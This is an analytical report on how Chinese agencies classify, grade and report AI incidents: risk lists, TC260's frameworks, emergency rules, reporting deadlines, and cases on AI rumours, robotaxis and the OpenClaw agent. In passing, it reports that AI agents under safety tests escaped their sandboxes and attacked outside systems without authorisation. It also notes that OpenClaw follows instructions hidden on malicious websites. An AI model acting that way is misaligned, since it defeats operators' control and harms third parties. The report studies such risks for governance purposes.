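Wang started with the technology's built-in weaknesses. Deep learning systems are hard to explain, a tiny change in the input can produce a wrong answer, and engineers struggle to locate and correct faults. Bias can enter the training data "intentionally or unintentionally". For these reasons, Wang said, AI is hard to use on a large scale where safety requirements are high and tolerance for error is low. Chen's list describes risks in less technical detail.

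Wang's second risk, like Chen's, starts with models that are much better at finding software flaws, but Wang also warned of "extreme loss of control". Wang said that several technology giants had recently reported incidents in which agents under safety evaluation escaped their sandboxes (sealed test environments), evaded their limits and attacked real outside systems without authorisation. Chen worries about the countries and organisations that might use the new capability, while Wang adds a case in which the model does damage that nobody ordered. Two days after it published Chen, the CAC's magazine was even blunter in its own commentary, which described an OpenAI model as "out of control" (失控).

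Wang's third risk was agents with deep access to a user's computer, such as OpenClaw, which attackers can use to get into a network. The fourth was misuse, from unlawful content to dangerous biology, along with falling demand for traditional labour. The fifth was "technological hegemony". Here Wang accused certain countries of using export controls, spreading their values through training data and publishing false test reports to smear other countries' models. The last accusation matters for incidents because a foreign laboratory that found a dangerous fault in a Chinese model could face the same charge.

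The CAC also blames foreign states, but under only one of five headings. Chen attributes political rumours to hostile forces, whereas Wang says only that people can use AI to produce unlawful and harmful information, which misleads users and pollutes online content.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the regulators' more technical list of AI dangers. China Media Project found that the first version, from September 2024, divided risks into those inherent in AI and those arising from its use, and considered the possibility that an AI could become autonomous and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, refined the risk classes and added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

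Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers nearly thirty risks, as a roadmap for future standards. Its drafters, who included experts from government-linked institutes, universities, Alibaba and Huawei, warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems. They wanted developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To guard against loss of control, they proposed that humans make the final decision at critical stages, and that systems have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

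The drafters also dealt with open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. The drafters warned that defects in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models". Chinese companies are leading publishers of open models, so China's own industry helps to create this danger. The drafters proposed only to assess the spread of flaws more carefully, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Chen, by contrast, mentions open-source agents, but his complaint about models is only about foreign closed-source ecosystems.

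Version 2.0 grades a risk by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, not by who caused the harm or why.

Parts of this non-binding framework later become standards. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry out version 1.0, and the ones on labelling AI-generated content were in force by autumn. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks.

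TC260 replaced version 2.0 with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, the day after Chen's article appeared. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the new version still classifies risks, matches them with technical responses and adds wider governance measures. Martin adds that the new version concentrates on autonomous agents and on AI in robots and other machines, and treats loss of control as a core risk.

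Officials presented version 3.0 in practical terms. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV said that companies carry the main responsibility and should be able to detect, locate and deal with problems. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, pointed to gaps in routine testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that China's regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision, give innovators room to make mistakes and correct them. Chen would probably not allow the same room for mistakes in a breach of the power grid.

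None of this proves that loss of control has become the regulators' main concern. Sheehan and Singer expect the control of political content to keep dominating the binding rules. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. Wang's statement carries more weight than an abstract entry in a list because it refers to actual incidents, but the CAC has not yet imposed a corresponding duty on developers.

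### How the two agencies would read the same failure

Much of the difference between the lists comes from the agencies' jobs. The MSS, whose work Greitens (2025) places at the centre of Xi's approach to governing, looks for a person or government behind an event. The CAC can order companies to change their products, so it has more use for knowing what went wrong. The lists suggest how each agency would approach a failure, though neither agency has published a procedure for the cases below.

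If a foreign company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese electricity supplier, the incident would be a loss of control under Wang's second risk. The CAC would want to know how the agent got out, which safeguard failed and whether Chinese developers had the same weakness. Under Chen's second risk, the important facts would be that a foreign model could enter critical infrastructure and that a foreign state might learn from the result. His ministry would ask who ran the test and what the agent copied. It would also have reason to doubt that the escape was an accident, because intelligence services can disguise an operation as one.

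The two agencies' responses would differ less if many false AI-generated posts about a bank appeared online. The CAC would treat the posts as unlawful content, order platforms to remove them and look for missing labels. The MSS would look for organisers abroad. Both agencies would want the posts removed and could work together on that, but they could disagree over how to explain the rumour's origin to the public.

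If a civil servant pasted confidential papers into a foreign chatbot, the MSS would have the clearer claim to handle the incident, because Chen describes almost exactly this case. The user's carelessness would have sent the data out of the country, even if the chatbot worked perfectly. A regulator reading Wang's five risks would find no direct match and would probably turn to data protection law.

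The ministry would find a failure of a Chinese model the hardest to fit into its list. If criminals modified a Chinese company's open model and used it to attack hospitals, the attack would be an example of a danger that TC260's experts described in 2025, and their remedy would start with the original model. Chen's second risk would cover the attack but would barely address the model's developer, unless investigators found foreign involvement. If the same model simply malfunctioned in a hospital and gave patients the wrong doses, Chen's nearest heading would be social governance, the only one under which he discusses faults in AI systems without blaming anyone.

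## How do China's emergency rules classify an AI incident?

China's emergency rules put most AI incidents in the same class as factory accidents and oil spills. Officials then grade each incident mainly by the harm it did, regardless of whether the cause was a software failure or an attack. No class is specific to AI, so officials have to fit AI failures into categories better suited to hacked websites and leaked databases.

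Four texts matter most. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 directs Party committees and government departments. The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents bind anyone who runs a network in China. The industry ministry's data incident plan covers companies in the sectors the ministry supervises. TC260's emergency guide, which is voluntary, is the only one written for generative AI.

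### Four classes of sudden incident

The CPC Central Committee and the State Council issued the emergency plan to replace one from 2005. They told officials to apply the comprehensive national security concept in full and divided sudden incidents into four classes.

| Class | Examples in the plan | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | Floods, earthquakes, forest fires | Ministry of Emergency Management |
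| Accidents (事故灾难) | Workplace and nuclear accidents, oil spills, incidents of cybersecurity, network data security and information security | CAC for the network, data and information incidents; Ministry of Emergency Management for workplace accidents |
| Public health incidents | Epidemics, mass poisoning, unsafe food and drugs | National Health Commission |
| Social security incidents (社会安全事件) | Crime, terrorism, mass incidents, ethnic, religious, financial and foreign-related incidents | Ministry of Public Security |

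"Social security" here means public order, not pensions. "Mass incident" is the official term for a protest or other crowd disturbance.

China's emergency rules class cybersecurity incidents as accidents, whatever their cause. A ransomware attack and a failed software update therefore belong to the same class, and the label "accident" doesn't mean that officials have ruled out a hostile actor. An incident can also belong to more than one class. If a foreign hacker broke into a bank, the break-in would be a cybersecurity incident, but it would also be a crime and probably a "foreign-related" incident, both of which come under social security. The drafters acknowledged that incidents often overlap or set one another off. They told officials to analyse each case and coordinate the response, but gave no rule for deciding which class takes priority.

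The choice of class affects how officials grade an incident and who leads the response. In the first three classes, officials grade an incident as especially major, major, relatively major or general, based on social harm, reach and similar factors. Social security incidents have separate grading rules, and the police lead the response to serious ones. Provincial leaders normally direct the response to incidents in the top two grades, city leaders those in the third grade and county leaders those in the fourth.

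AI appears once in the plan, in a clause on monitoring, and is not on the plan's list of incidents. The clause calls for better monitoring of many things, including the weather, objects in space, traffic, infectious diseases, the movement of people, unusual financial activity, and "网络数据安全、人工智能安全等" (network data security, AI safety and so on), to catch early signs of trouble that could lead to a sudden incident.

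*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reads more into this clause, arguing that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The first claim is too strong, because the clause only lists things for officials to watch, including ordinary traffic. Xi's April 2025 call for an AI emergency response system and TC260's warnings about weapons and loss of control provide better support for the second claim.

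Two general clauses could matter more in a serious AI failure. Officials must immediately report any event that might grow into a major or especially major one, whatever its current grade. They must also "decisively" raise the level of response to extreme events that are improbable, dangerous and outside normal experience. An AI system escaping its operators' control could fall under both clauses, though the rules do not include that example.

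The State Council has since issued a plan for modernising the emergency system between 2026 and 2030. The plan concentrates on workplace safety and natural disasters, according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026). Xinhua's summary does not mention AI incidents.

### TC260's guide for generative AI

TC260 released a draft of its emergency guide for comment in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025) describes it as a guide for both generative AI service providers and the departments that respond to incidents.

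The guide has ten categories of incident, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). As Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains, TC260 took its method of classification from GB/T 20986-2023, a national standard for cybersecurity incidents in general. The standard's ten categories are:

- malicious programs
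- cyberattacks
- data security
- information content
- faults in equipment and facilities
- operating violations
- hidden security dangers
- abnormal behaviour
- force majeure
- other incidents

Equipment faults and force majeure can cause incidents without an attacker, but most of the AI-specific material concerns content, data and cyberattacks. AI Safety in China reports that the content category covers unlawful and harmful information, as well as models that share hacking or data theft techniques. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoned training data. Attacks include tampering with a model or flooding a service with requests until it stops.

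TC260 grades an incident by the importance of the services and data affected, the business loss and the social harm. The attacker's identity and motive are not grading factors. Examples include large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security at Level 1, the most serious, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data at Level 2. These are only illustrations, but they suggest that a false story could be graded above a very large leak if officials thought it endangered the state. That would fit a doctrine that puts political security first.

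The guide sets out duties for each stage of an emergency:

- **Preparation:** Companies write a response plan for each type and level of incident, set up a response team and hold drills. They also keep keyword libraries and a database of known risks.
- **Monitoring and warning:** They watch the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the system's traffic in real time, with automatic alerts.
- **Response:** They grade the incident, activate the plan and contain the harm, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model. They report incidents at Level 3 and above to regulators immediately, and handle lesser ones through routine reports.
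- **Review:** They audit what happened, share the lessons and update their plans and training.

TC260 expected some incidents to have no attacker. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes two worked cases in the draft, both about what a model tells people: one involved biased output and the other misleading medical information. AI Safety in China found no reference to loss of control in the final guide and only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks. TC260 made loss of control a core risk in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, issued a year after the guide.

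### Reporting within hours

The CAC's reporting rules took effect on 1 November 2025. In its official Q&A, the CAC defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and applications in it, and negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause can be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a defect or fault in software or hardware, or force majeure. The definition would therefore cover an AI system's accidental deletion of a company's records if the wider effect was serious enough.

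An annex to the rules gives numerical thresholds, which *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025) sets out in detail. An incident needs to meet only one threshold to reach a grade, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025).

| Grade | Critical infrastructure completely down | People who lose an essential service | People whose data leaks | Direct loss |
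|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | Over 6 hours | Over 10 million | Over 100 million | Over 100 million yuan |
| Major | Over 1 hour | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan |
| Relatively major | Over 10 minutes | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan |

Anything smaller is a general incident. English names for the grades vary. Most translators use "major" for the second grade, but Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025) uses it for the third.

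Some criteria have no numerical thresholds. For example, the grade of an "important data" leak depends on how seriously it threatens national security and social stability. Important data is a legal category for data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Every grade also has a catch-all for other threats of similar seriousness. These provisions let officials raise the grade of an incident that caused little measurable damage.

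The deadlines depend on who runs the network, and the clock starts when the operator discovers the incident.

| Operator | First report | Deadline | Next step for the top two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The department that protects the sector, and the police | 1 hour | CAC and Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central Party and state bodies | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | CAC within 1 hour |
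| Everyone else | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | CAC within 1 hour |

Operators must also tell the police promptly if they suspect a crime, whatever kind of network they run.

Lawyers disagree about whether operators must report general incidents, the lowest grade. Latham & Watkins advise that the reporting deadlines apply even to these. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* puts the threshold at the relatively major grade, and Article 4 supports this reading. China Law Library's English version, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, requires operators to grade an incident first and then report it if it falls in the top three grades. Yang adds that the official reporting website offers only those three grades, but notes that cautious companies may still want to report lesser incidents.

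The first report must include the type and grade of the incident, its effects and the steps taken so far. If the operator doesn't yet know the cause, it can report it later, along with any clues about an attacker, the route in and the weaknesses used. It must submit a final report on causes, responsibility and lessons within 30 days after the incident ends. An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. Late or false reports that lead to serious harm bring heavier penalties.

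### The industry ministry's data plan

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has had its own plan for data incidents since November 2024. The plan defines a data incident as one in which data is tampered with, destroyed, leaked, or unlawfully acquired or used, harming national security, the public interest or someone's lawful rights. The ministry grades incidents by their effect on national security, company networks, production and the economy.

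The ministry's thresholds differ from the CAC's. A direct loss of 60 million yuan makes an incident major under the CAC's rules but only relatively major under the ministry's plan, which sets the threshold at 100 million yuan for a major incident and 1 billion for an especially major one. A company covered by both sets of rules could have to report the same event at two different grades.

A company that judges an incident to be relatively major or worse must tell the local regulator immediately. If the regulator provisionally puts the incident in the top two grades, it must telephone the ministry within 10 minutes of discovering the incident and send a written report within 30. The ministry then passes the report to the national body that coordinates data security. Ministry officials direct the response to incidents in the top two grades, local regulators direct the response to those in the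 third, and companies handle general incidents themselves.

Under the ministry's rules, as under the CAC's, an incident can count as serious even without a culprit. The ministry's reporting form has a space for a short description of the cause and boxes for the type, sensitivity and volume of data, but no separate box for an attacker. Companies must still preserve traces and evidence, and the ministry can set up a team to trace the source of the most serious incidents.

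### A worked example: the power company's agent

Imagine that an electricity supplier in a Chinese city uses an AI agent, built on a Chinese model, to manage customer accounts. The agent misreads an instruction and deletes billing records. As a result, 150,000 customers cannot pay bills or report faults online for nine hours, and the company loses 6 million yuan. The power stays on, and nobody has broken into the company's systems.

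The CAC's definition covers this incident because it includes human error and software faults, which don't require an attacker. The loss exceeds 5 million yuan, which is enough to make the incident "relatively major", although it's less clear whether customers who can't reach a website have lost an "essential service". Under the national plan, the event is an accident, the CAC is the lead agency, and city leaders would normally command the response. If the customer system is not critical information infrastructure, the company has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office.

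TC260's category is harder to determine. The destroyed records suggest a data security incident, but an official could also classify it as an operating violation or an equipment fault. The guide may not formally apply if the company uses the agent only internally, because TC260 wrote it for generative AI services and the 2023 interim measures behind it cover services to the public.

Each row in the next table changes one fact and leaves the rest of the story as it was.

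| Changed fact | What the texts settle | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent also stops the grid's control system, and 1.2 million people lose power for two hours | Still an accident, now major; provincial leaders normally command | The control system is critical infrastructure, so the police hear within an hour |
| The agent sends customers a false political story | An information content incident, with the CAC in the lead | Officials could raise the grade as far as especially major |
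| The agent sends important data to a server abroad | A data security incident, at least relatively major | The final grade, and whether the industry ministry has a role |
| Investigators find that a foreign intruder controlled the agent | A cyberattack, with the same grade for the same damage; the company informs the police | Whether officials move it to the social security class |

**Control systems.** The power cut passes the one-million-person threshold for a major incident. A two-hour outage of critical infrastructure would also qualify. Officials decide which systems count as critical infrastructure, and a grid's control system is a strong candidate. If they include it, the company would have one hour to report to the police and to the department that protects the energy sector. That department would then have 30 minutes to inform the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. Under the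 national plan, the National Energy Administration and State Grid, among others, are responsible for emergency power and repairs, while the CAC coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents. Energy officials would probably restore the supply while the CAC dealt with the agent, but the plan does not divide the work this precisely.

**False political content.** Suppose the story claims that Party leaders ordered power cuts to punish the city, and people repost it 150,000 times. One of the CAC's thresholds for an especially major incident is 100,000 reposts, but in Yang's account it applies to harmful information spread through senior Party and government systems or key news websites, not through a power company's messages. Officials would have to use the catch-all for other threats, or treat the story as the kind of misinformation in TC260's Level 1 example. Either way, the grade would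 depend on their view of the political danger. If a crowd then protested outside the company's offices, that would be a mass incident, and the police would lead the response if it became serious.

**Data sent abroad.** The agent might copy plans of the city's substations to a foreign AI company's server. If the authorities class the plans as important data, the incident's grade depends on how serious a threat they think the leak poses to national security. The original loss of 6 million yuan already makes the incident at least relatively major. The industry ministry's role is doubtful because its thresholds refer to industrial, telecommunications and radio data, and an electricity supplier may answer to energy regulators instead. If the plans were state secrets, neither the ministry's plan nor the CAC's usual procedure would apply, since both refer such cases to other rules. The MSS could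 also get involved under espionage law, even if nobody at the company intended the leak.

Finding a foreign intruder would change the TC260 category to cyberattack but not the numerical grade, because the damage would be the same. Officials could still raise the grade if they thought the intruder posed a wider threat to national security. The company would have to report a suspected crime to the police and pass on what it knew about the attacker. Under the national plan, the event would still be a cybersecurity incident and therefore an accident, but it would also look like a crime and a foreign-related incident. The police would have grounds to take over from the CAC. The plan does not name the MSS as a lead agency for any class, so the ministry would have to rely on its powers under other laws.

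### What the rules leave open

The hardest case for these rules is an agent that does harm on its own while everything around it works normally. Zhang and colleagues quote a 2026 warning from CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, that the OpenClaw agent could misunderstand its user and "completely delete important information such as emails and core production data". The CAC's list of causes is broad enough to include such a deletion, but the official who classifies it has to choose between a data incident, a software fault and an operating violation by the user. The choice affects who appears responsible, for instance the developer for a software fault, or the company or its staff for an operating violation.

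The choice is less reliable because an operator has to give the type of incident in its first report, within hours, but may explain the cause later. A malfunctioning agent can look much like one under someone else's control, so a company might report a malfunction as an attack, or the reverse. The rules allow corrections, but by the time a company makes one, the police may already have the case and officials may have made a public statement. The national plan ordinarily calls for a first press conference within 24 hours when a major incident has killed or injured many people or had a large effect on society.

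The duty to report falls on whoever runs the affected network. A model's developer may know much more about the fault, but unless it runs the affected system, the CAC's rules reach it only through contracts that require service providers to tell operators about incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts the duty on the model's provider. According to Zhang and colleagues, the provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That is much longer than China's one-hour limit, but the report comes from the company best placed to find the same fault elsewhere.

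A fault spread across many users could go unreported under the Chinese system. If the same model deleted records at 500 small companies and each lost 100,000 yuan, the total would be 50 million yuan, enough for a major incident. But each company's loss would be far below the 5 million yuan threshold, and on the narrower reading of Article 4, none would have to report it. The rules, as lawyers and translators describe them, contain no formula for adding up such losses.

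Near misses are another gap, because the CAC's definition of an incident requires harm. An agent that escaped a test environment but damaged nothing would not meet it. Other rules cover part of this gap. Latham & Watkins point out that since January 2025, companies that handle network data have had to report security defects in network products and services within 24 hours if the defects threaten national security or the public interest. The industry ministry also asks companies to report likely data incidents before they happen. It isn't clear that a model's tendency to disobey instructions would count as a security defect.

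China is not unusual here. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a mainly Chinese writing group, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Its definition of an AI incident is broader than the CAC's definition of a cybersecurity incident and includes physical injury and violations of people's rights. Under that definition, a hospital model that gave patients the wrong doses would clearly have caused an AI incident. Under the CAC's rules, officials would first have to find harm to a network, data or an application, and there might be none if the hospital's computers were working perfectly.

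## When is an AI harm inside China treated as a threat to stability?

Chinese officials rarely describe an AI harm inside China as a threat to stability, at least in public. Police say almost every AI-made rumour "disrupts public order", but that phrase comes from the definition of a minor offence, and police have used similar words about a joke. Regulators have handled robotaxi failures as traffic and product problems, the OpenClaw agent as a cybersecurity risk, and job losses as a welfare issue. The clearest sign of worry about stability followed protests in Wuhan in 2024, although no AI system had failed.

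### What the police mean by public order

"Public order" (公共秩序) is a less serious matter in Chinese law than the English term suggests. The Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers offences too minor for the criminal courts, lets police detain people for five to ten days, and fine them up to 1,000 yuan, for deliberately disrupting public order with rumours or false reports of disasters, epidemics or other emergencies. Under the Criminal Law, people who invent such an emergency and seriously disrupt social order face up to three years in prison, or three to seven years if the consequences are serious. Neither provision requires any danger to the state. The police cited both when they publicised ten AI rumour cases in November 2026, and 新华网's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026) carried the announcement in full.

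Officials make a stronger claim when they say something harms "social stability" (社会稳定), a term that also appears in the National Security Law's article on sudden incidents. A claim that it harms political security is stronger still.

| Case | Who acted | Legal ground | Official wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake train crash, Gansu, 2023 | Local police | "Picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a criminal charge | "False and untrue information" | Detention |
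| Images of a buried boy, Tibet earthquake, 2025 | Police in Qinghai | Public-order law | Misled the public | Administrative detention |
| Fake flood in a park, Sichuan, 2026 | District police | Not specified | Damage to "social stability" | Administrative penalty, order to delete |
| Fake bridge collapse, Zhangjiajie, 2026 | Local police | Not specified for this case | Public panic, disruption of public order | Criminal measures before trial |
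| Robotaxi outage, Wuhan, 2026 | City police, transport bureau, three central agencies | Control of permits | "System failure" | Service halted, new permits frozen |
| OpenClaw's weak security, 2026 | Technical bodies linked to central agencies | None, advice only | "Extremely fragile" default settings | Warnings and guidelines |

### AI-made rumours

The Gansu case was probably the first time Chinese police detained someone over the use of ChatGPT. According to Zheng's *South China Morning Post* report *ChatGPT*, county cyber police found an article claiming that a train accident had killed nine people. More than 20 accounts had posted it on a Baidu blogging platform, and it had received over 15,000 clicks. Police traced it to a company owned by a man surnamed Hong and detained him.

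*Police in Gansu hold man they say spread fake news* (Zhang, 2023) reports that police suspected Hong of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague charge that the authorities also use against dissidents. In this case the police thought he was after money. Fortune (2023) called the detention one of the first enforcement actions under China's new deepfake rules. Hong had used an American chatbot, but the charge did not depend on that.

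After an earthquake struck Dingri County in Tibet on 7 January 2025, pictures of a boy buried in rubble received tens of thousands of shares, comments and likes. Newsgd's *Chinese netizen detained for fabricating link* reports that the original author had posted them the previous November and said they were AI-generated. Police detained a person in Qinghai for falsely linking them to the earthquake. The offence was making a false claim about a disaster, and using AI to create a distressing picture was not enough to commit it.

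The ten cases from November 2026 show how hard it is to predict the penalty. Police took criminal measures, such as detention or bail before trial, against the people behind three of them: the bridge video, a fake flood at a Guangzhou night market, and pictures in which a man posed as a police officer. The other seven cases led to administrative penalties. Among them were a false claim that a norovirus outbreak had closed schools, a story about swapped university entrance exam papers, and a video of a factory making poisonous rice. Stories like these could bring angry parents onto the streets more easily than the bridge video could, yet the police treated them less severely.

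The police also treat similar acts differently. In June 2026 they gave a man in Guangxi an administrative penalty for AI-made interviews with people in police uniform. They said he had seriously undermined "the credibility of public security authorities", according to Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026). By November, a man who posed as an officer himself faced criminal measures, although the police described the harm in milder terms.

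A man surnamed Li photographed a park in Meishan, Sichuan, and used an AI tool to make it look flooded. In 千龙网's *视频丨AI生成视频拼接虚假场景 这些涉台风信息都是谣言！* (2026), the deputy head of the district's cyber police says that the picture could easily cause panic and damage "social stability". The officer seems to have used the phrase to stress that the rumour was serious. Li received an ordinary administrative penalty, and there is no sign that the reference to stability brought in another agency or a heavier law.

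The use of AI appears to make little difference to how police punish false information. In July 2026 police in Zhejiang detained a man for seven days over a flood video he had edited together from footage of other places. A man in Guangxi received the same penalty for a false message about a citywide power cut, which had led some people to stockpile goods. 中华网's *网民制作发布汛情虚假视频被刑拘* (2026) describes both cases without mentioning AI. 内蒙古新闻网's *AI生成虚假视频扰乱公共秩序 发布者被行政拘留七日* (2026) reports that a person who published an AI-generated video was also detained for seven days.

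Many cases have no plausible connection to the state's survival. OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026) describes a man who wanted to frighten his wife with an AI-made picture of himself in the Yellow River. Police launched a full search and then detained him. In August 2026 police publicised 14 rumour cases, including fake car crashes, to protect "the lawful rights and interests of businesses", according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). Police also detained two men who had claimed that male giant pandas had mated, apparently using an AI-made image. Newswav's *Two men detained in China* quotes police complaining of a "negative social impact".

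These cases are a heavily biased sample, because the police choose which ones to publish, and they publish them as warnings. They have little reason to publicize a convincing deepfake of a Party leader. If a chatbot gave a politically sensitive answer, its developer, who already has to register with the CAC, would probably receive a private order. The absence of such cases from police bulletins is therefore weak evidence that officials don't worry about them.

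The CAC's own list of AI-made fake news is slightly more political. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* reports that the list included a false death rate for people born in the 1980s, a supposed ban on food delivery in Guangzhou and a fruit seller supposedly fined 1.4 million yuan for having no licence. The last two are complaints about heavy-handed government.

### Censorship without a security claim

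The response to the Dingri earthquake in Tibet is a reason not to take the official wording at face value. While police were explaining the fake earthquake pictures to the public, the authorities were also silencing people who had used no AI. Nyidon's *21 Tibetan netizens interrogated and punished for sharing updates on Dingri earthquake* reports that the authorities summoned 21 Tibetans and accused them of spreading "false information". They reportedly banned them from posting or live streaming, and removed photos and videos of the disaster. Nyidon writes for Phayul, a Tibetan exile outlet, and the Chinese authorities would dispute this account.

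After a flood in Tibet in August 2026, the authorities punished at least ten people for spreading rumours. Human Rights Watch's *Tibet Flood Victims Have a Right to Be Heard* (2026) also says the organisation received reports that officials had barred journalists from the disaster zone. Official media used AI-generated images to show how the mudslide had supposedly begun.

Neither case involved an AI failure, but both are relevant to how officials might handle one. The authorities can restrict discussion for political reasons while accusing people only of a minor public-order offence. An observer may therefore learn more about their reasons from where an incident happens and who is talking about it than from the charge.

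### Robotaxis and driver assistance

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Some passengers spent nearly two hours inside. The police called it a "system failure" the next day, while the investigation was still under way, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). They reported no injuries.

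凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) adds that several vehicles ran into the stationary taxis and that the emergency buttons failed to bring effective help. It attributes the outage to a lost connection with the company's cloud platform, which made the cars stop in place as a precaution.

Wuhan's police gave a technical explanation from the start, although a fleet stopping all at once on the city's main roads could easily have raised fears of sabotage, especially before anyone knew the cause. People discussed the outage openly on Chinese social media. The city's transport bureau began an inquiry and promised to publish the results. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

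The central government's response was tougher than its language. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that three agencies summoned officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review the vehicles' safety. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits, so even companies with no part in the outage could not add cars or expand to another city, though they kept their existing services.

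The government handled the robotaxis as it would a defective product. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that permits were available again by late July. Wuhan residents could hail some cars in the suburbs from August. In November local officials were still describing road tests ahead of a phased commercial return, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Meanwhile, the drafters of a mandatory national standard wanted self-driving systems to cope safely on their own when they lose their connection or remote help.

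The earlier freeze was a response to protests in 2024 by Wuhan residents, who feared that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. According to the same Bloomberg report, regulators froze approvals for several months late that year "to calm public sentiment", even though the cars were working and the government wanted to promote the industry.

Deaths alone don't seem to make officials treat an AI harm as a threat to stability. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a motorway barrier in Anhui seconds after it had been using driver assistance, and three people died. The next month, the industry ministry told carmakers to test such systems properly and stop exaggerating their abilities in advertisements. Again, officials treated the problem as a matter of product safety and consumer protection.

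### OpenClaw, from craze to caution

OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026 with help from cloud companies that offered one-click installation. One weakness is that the agent can follow instructions hidden on a malicious website as if they came from its user.

*China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Xinhua published a warning about OpenClaw on WeChat on 8 March, and that CNCERT called the agent's default settings "extremely fragile" two days later. A vulnerability database under the industry ministry then issued "six dos and six don'ts", which included installing official updates and giving the agent as few permissions as possible, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).

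On 13 March, a police ministry centre warned that many OpenClaw installations were directly exposed to the internet. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association issued guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

All of this was advice, though officials did want to slow the craze, which had reached local governments as well as companies and individuals, as MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) found. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that CNCERT also saw serious risks for sectors such as finance and energy. But the reported harms were smaller. OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026) records unexpectedly large bills from an agent that kept running, and academic fraud.

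Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that marketing had made people afraid of losing their place in the job market unless they learned to use agents, and that state-funded media tried to calm them. Many users moved to Chinese versions that they considered safer. The media campaign is some evidence that officials were watching the public mood as well as the software, though they presented the problem as one of cybersecurity.

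### Job losses and emotional dependence

Officials mostly discuss AI job losses as a welfare problem. The State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030, published on 17 June 2026, calls for research into a system to monitor AI's effect on jobs and an early-warning mechanism for jobs at risk. The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs* points out that nothing in the plan exists yet, because the government promises more to "research" and "explore" than to build. Bloomberg reported that the authorities intend to use data on industrial electricity, social insurance and mobile payments, but the plan mentions only better monitoring and data-sharing.

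Official descriptions of the plan use the word "stability". *China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026) reports that the government wants to maintain "overall employment stability". Here the word means steady employment, not an absence of protest. The science ministry's newspaper, 科技日报, opened its report on the plan, *国务院印发规划：推动人工智能赋能就业* (2026), by calling employment the most basic part of people's livelihood (就业是最基本的民生), and then concentrated on how AI could create work.

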